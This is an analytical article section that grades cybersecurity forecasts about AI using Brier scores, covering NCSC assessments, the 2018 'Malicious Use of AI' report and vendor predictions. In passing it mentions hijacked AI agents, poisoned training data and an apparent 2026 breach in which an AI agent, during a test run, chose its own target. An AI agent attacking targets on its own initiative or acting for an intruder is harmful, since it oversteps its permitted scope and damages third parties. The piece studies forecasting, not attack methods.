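### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the NCSC's "unlikely" means 30%, its forecast on automated attacks scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

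| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected score, where lower is better, by stating a probability they don't believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% will average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 over many such events. One who understates the chance at 5% will average about 0.27, and one who always says 50% will get 0.25.

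Six of the judgements in the NCSC's May 2025 table have proved largely or entirely correct. If "almost certain" is taken as 97.5% and "highly likely" as 85%, their average score is about 0.008, which is close to perfect. But that is barely better than the 0.01 a forecaster would have scored by giving 90% to everything attackers were already starting to do.

Adding the judgement on automated attacks raises the average to about 0.02 if the event has not happened, and to about 0.08 if it has. The grade on that judgement therefore matters more than all the others combined, and it depends on a definition the agency never gave. This is a strong reason to agree on the definition before the deadline.

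The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered ransomware by 2028 is bolder. At a probability of 85%, it will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, so a miss would outweigh dozens of successful safe forecasts. It is also more useful to a hospital or airport than another forecast that attacks will become more efficient, because it predicts an event with victims.

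### Predictions from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors including Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, focused on technology that existed or seemed plausible within about five years, so its predictions were due around 2023. It gave no probabilities, so the predictions can't be graded with a Brier score.

| Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
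| AI takes over the labour of targeted phishing | By January 2024, AI could write convincing lures | Borne out, roughly on time |
| Attackers impersonate people with synthetic speech | In early 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues | Borne out, scale unknown |
| Attackers exploit software flaws through automated hacking | Agents did much of the work in real intrusions from 2025 | Borne out, about two years late |
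| Attackers exploit AI systems through doctored inputs and poisoned data | Attackers of AI systems have mostly taken keys and passwords | Not borne out as a common method |

The forecasts were most accurate about old crimes that AI made cheaper to commit, and least accurate about attacks on AI systems, where forecasters extrapolated from the methods researchers were studying at the time. One such method was altering an image classifier's input, which criminals had little reason to do when they could steal an access key and sell it.

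The prediction of automated hacking was correct, but the threat arrived later than forecast. An organisation that had prepared for it by 2023 would have spent money early, while one that decided in 2023 that the prediction had failed would have been unprepared two years later. A missed deadline is evidence about the speed of change, but it doesn't show that the threat won't arrive.

### What vendors predict and what they sell

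Security and research companies publish predictions every year, usually without probabilities. IBM's market-share forecast can't be graded because its key terms are undefined, a common problem.

In October 2025, the research company Forrester predicted that a deployment of AI agents would cause a publicly disclosed breach in 2026 and lead to dismissals. The Hugging Face breach fulfils the first part if a test run counts as a deployment. Dismissals depend on how an employer reacts, which has little to do with the threat. Combining the two predictions makes the forecast more memorable but harder to grade fairly, because a forecaster could be right about the danger and wrong about the dismissals.

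In 2024, Gartner made the more testable prediction that abuse of AI agents would account for a quarter of enterprise breaches by 2028. In the NCSC's latest figures, most incidents at large organisations still begin in familiar ways, which suggests that the prediction is far from coming true. But these figures may undercount agent abuse, because an intruder who hijacks an agent often acts through its legitimate account, and investigators may record the case as misuse of a valid account. Gartner's prediction will be hard to grade unless investigators start recording whether an agent was involved.

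Commercial bias in such predictions doesn't always favour exotic threats. Companies that sell general security services gain when customers worry about old software and weak passwords, just as companies that sell monitoring for agents gain when customers fear hijacked agents. ITPro quotes executives at two general security firms, Bridewell and Infinity Group, who stressed that AI was worsening familiar weaknesses. They were probably right, but their firms are also paid to fix those weaknesses.

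Readers can allow for this by asking what a company would have lost by predicting the opposite. IBM's analysts gave up a chance to sell something new when they reported that AI had not changed attackers' methods, so their statement is better evidence than another warning about an emerging threat. Government agencies have interests too. In its review, as techUK summarises it, the NCSC presents a planned law as a powerful lever and invites industry to build agents for Cyber Shield, a national defence programme that the agency helps run. A forecast of more attacks on organisations with poor basic security fits those aims.

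### Is "the same attacks, faster" the safer bet?

Forecasts that attackers would do familiar things faster have the best record. The NCSC has made this prediction in every edition of its forecast since January 2024, and its incident data supports the prediction. The most successful predictions from 2018 were similar. Forecasts of new targets, including those about poisoned data and mass attacks on AI platforms, have mostly been early or wrong.

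Part of this success comes from how broad the categories are. Almost any intrusion begins with a deceived person, a stolen credential or a software flaw, so analysts can describe nearly every AI-assisted attack as an existing technique. The language is also flexible. The May 2025 assessment predicts that attackers' use of AI will not create "novel threat vectors", then calls AI systems an "additional threat vector" that attackers will almost certainly exploit. These statements are compatible because the first concerns AI as a tool and the second AI as a target, but few outcomes would prove the assessment wrong.

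None of the NCSC's public judgements to 2027, including this one, states how much faster attacks will become, which is the number a defender needs most. A company that installs updates within three days is safe from attackers who need five days after a fix appears, but not from attackers who need five hours, even though both use the same technique.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI models would gain new abilities. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, and the NCSC thought advanced attacks would still require skilled people. Forecasters have also tended to overestimate how quickly criminals would change their targets, as IBM did in expecting them to attack AI platforms. To correct for both errors, a forecaster should shorten estimates of when an attack becomes possible but keep a separate, longer estimate for when criminals adopt it.

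Attacks by AI agents fit neither correction, because no human attacker has to adopt the technology first. The delay between AI gaining an ability and attackers using it has made "the same attacks, faster" a reliable forecast, but that delay disappears when the agent chooses the target. The 2018 paper covered only malicious use, and the NCSC's first two assessments dealt with hostile actors. The method that best predicts next year's incident counts therefore gave no warning of the most unusual breach of 2026.
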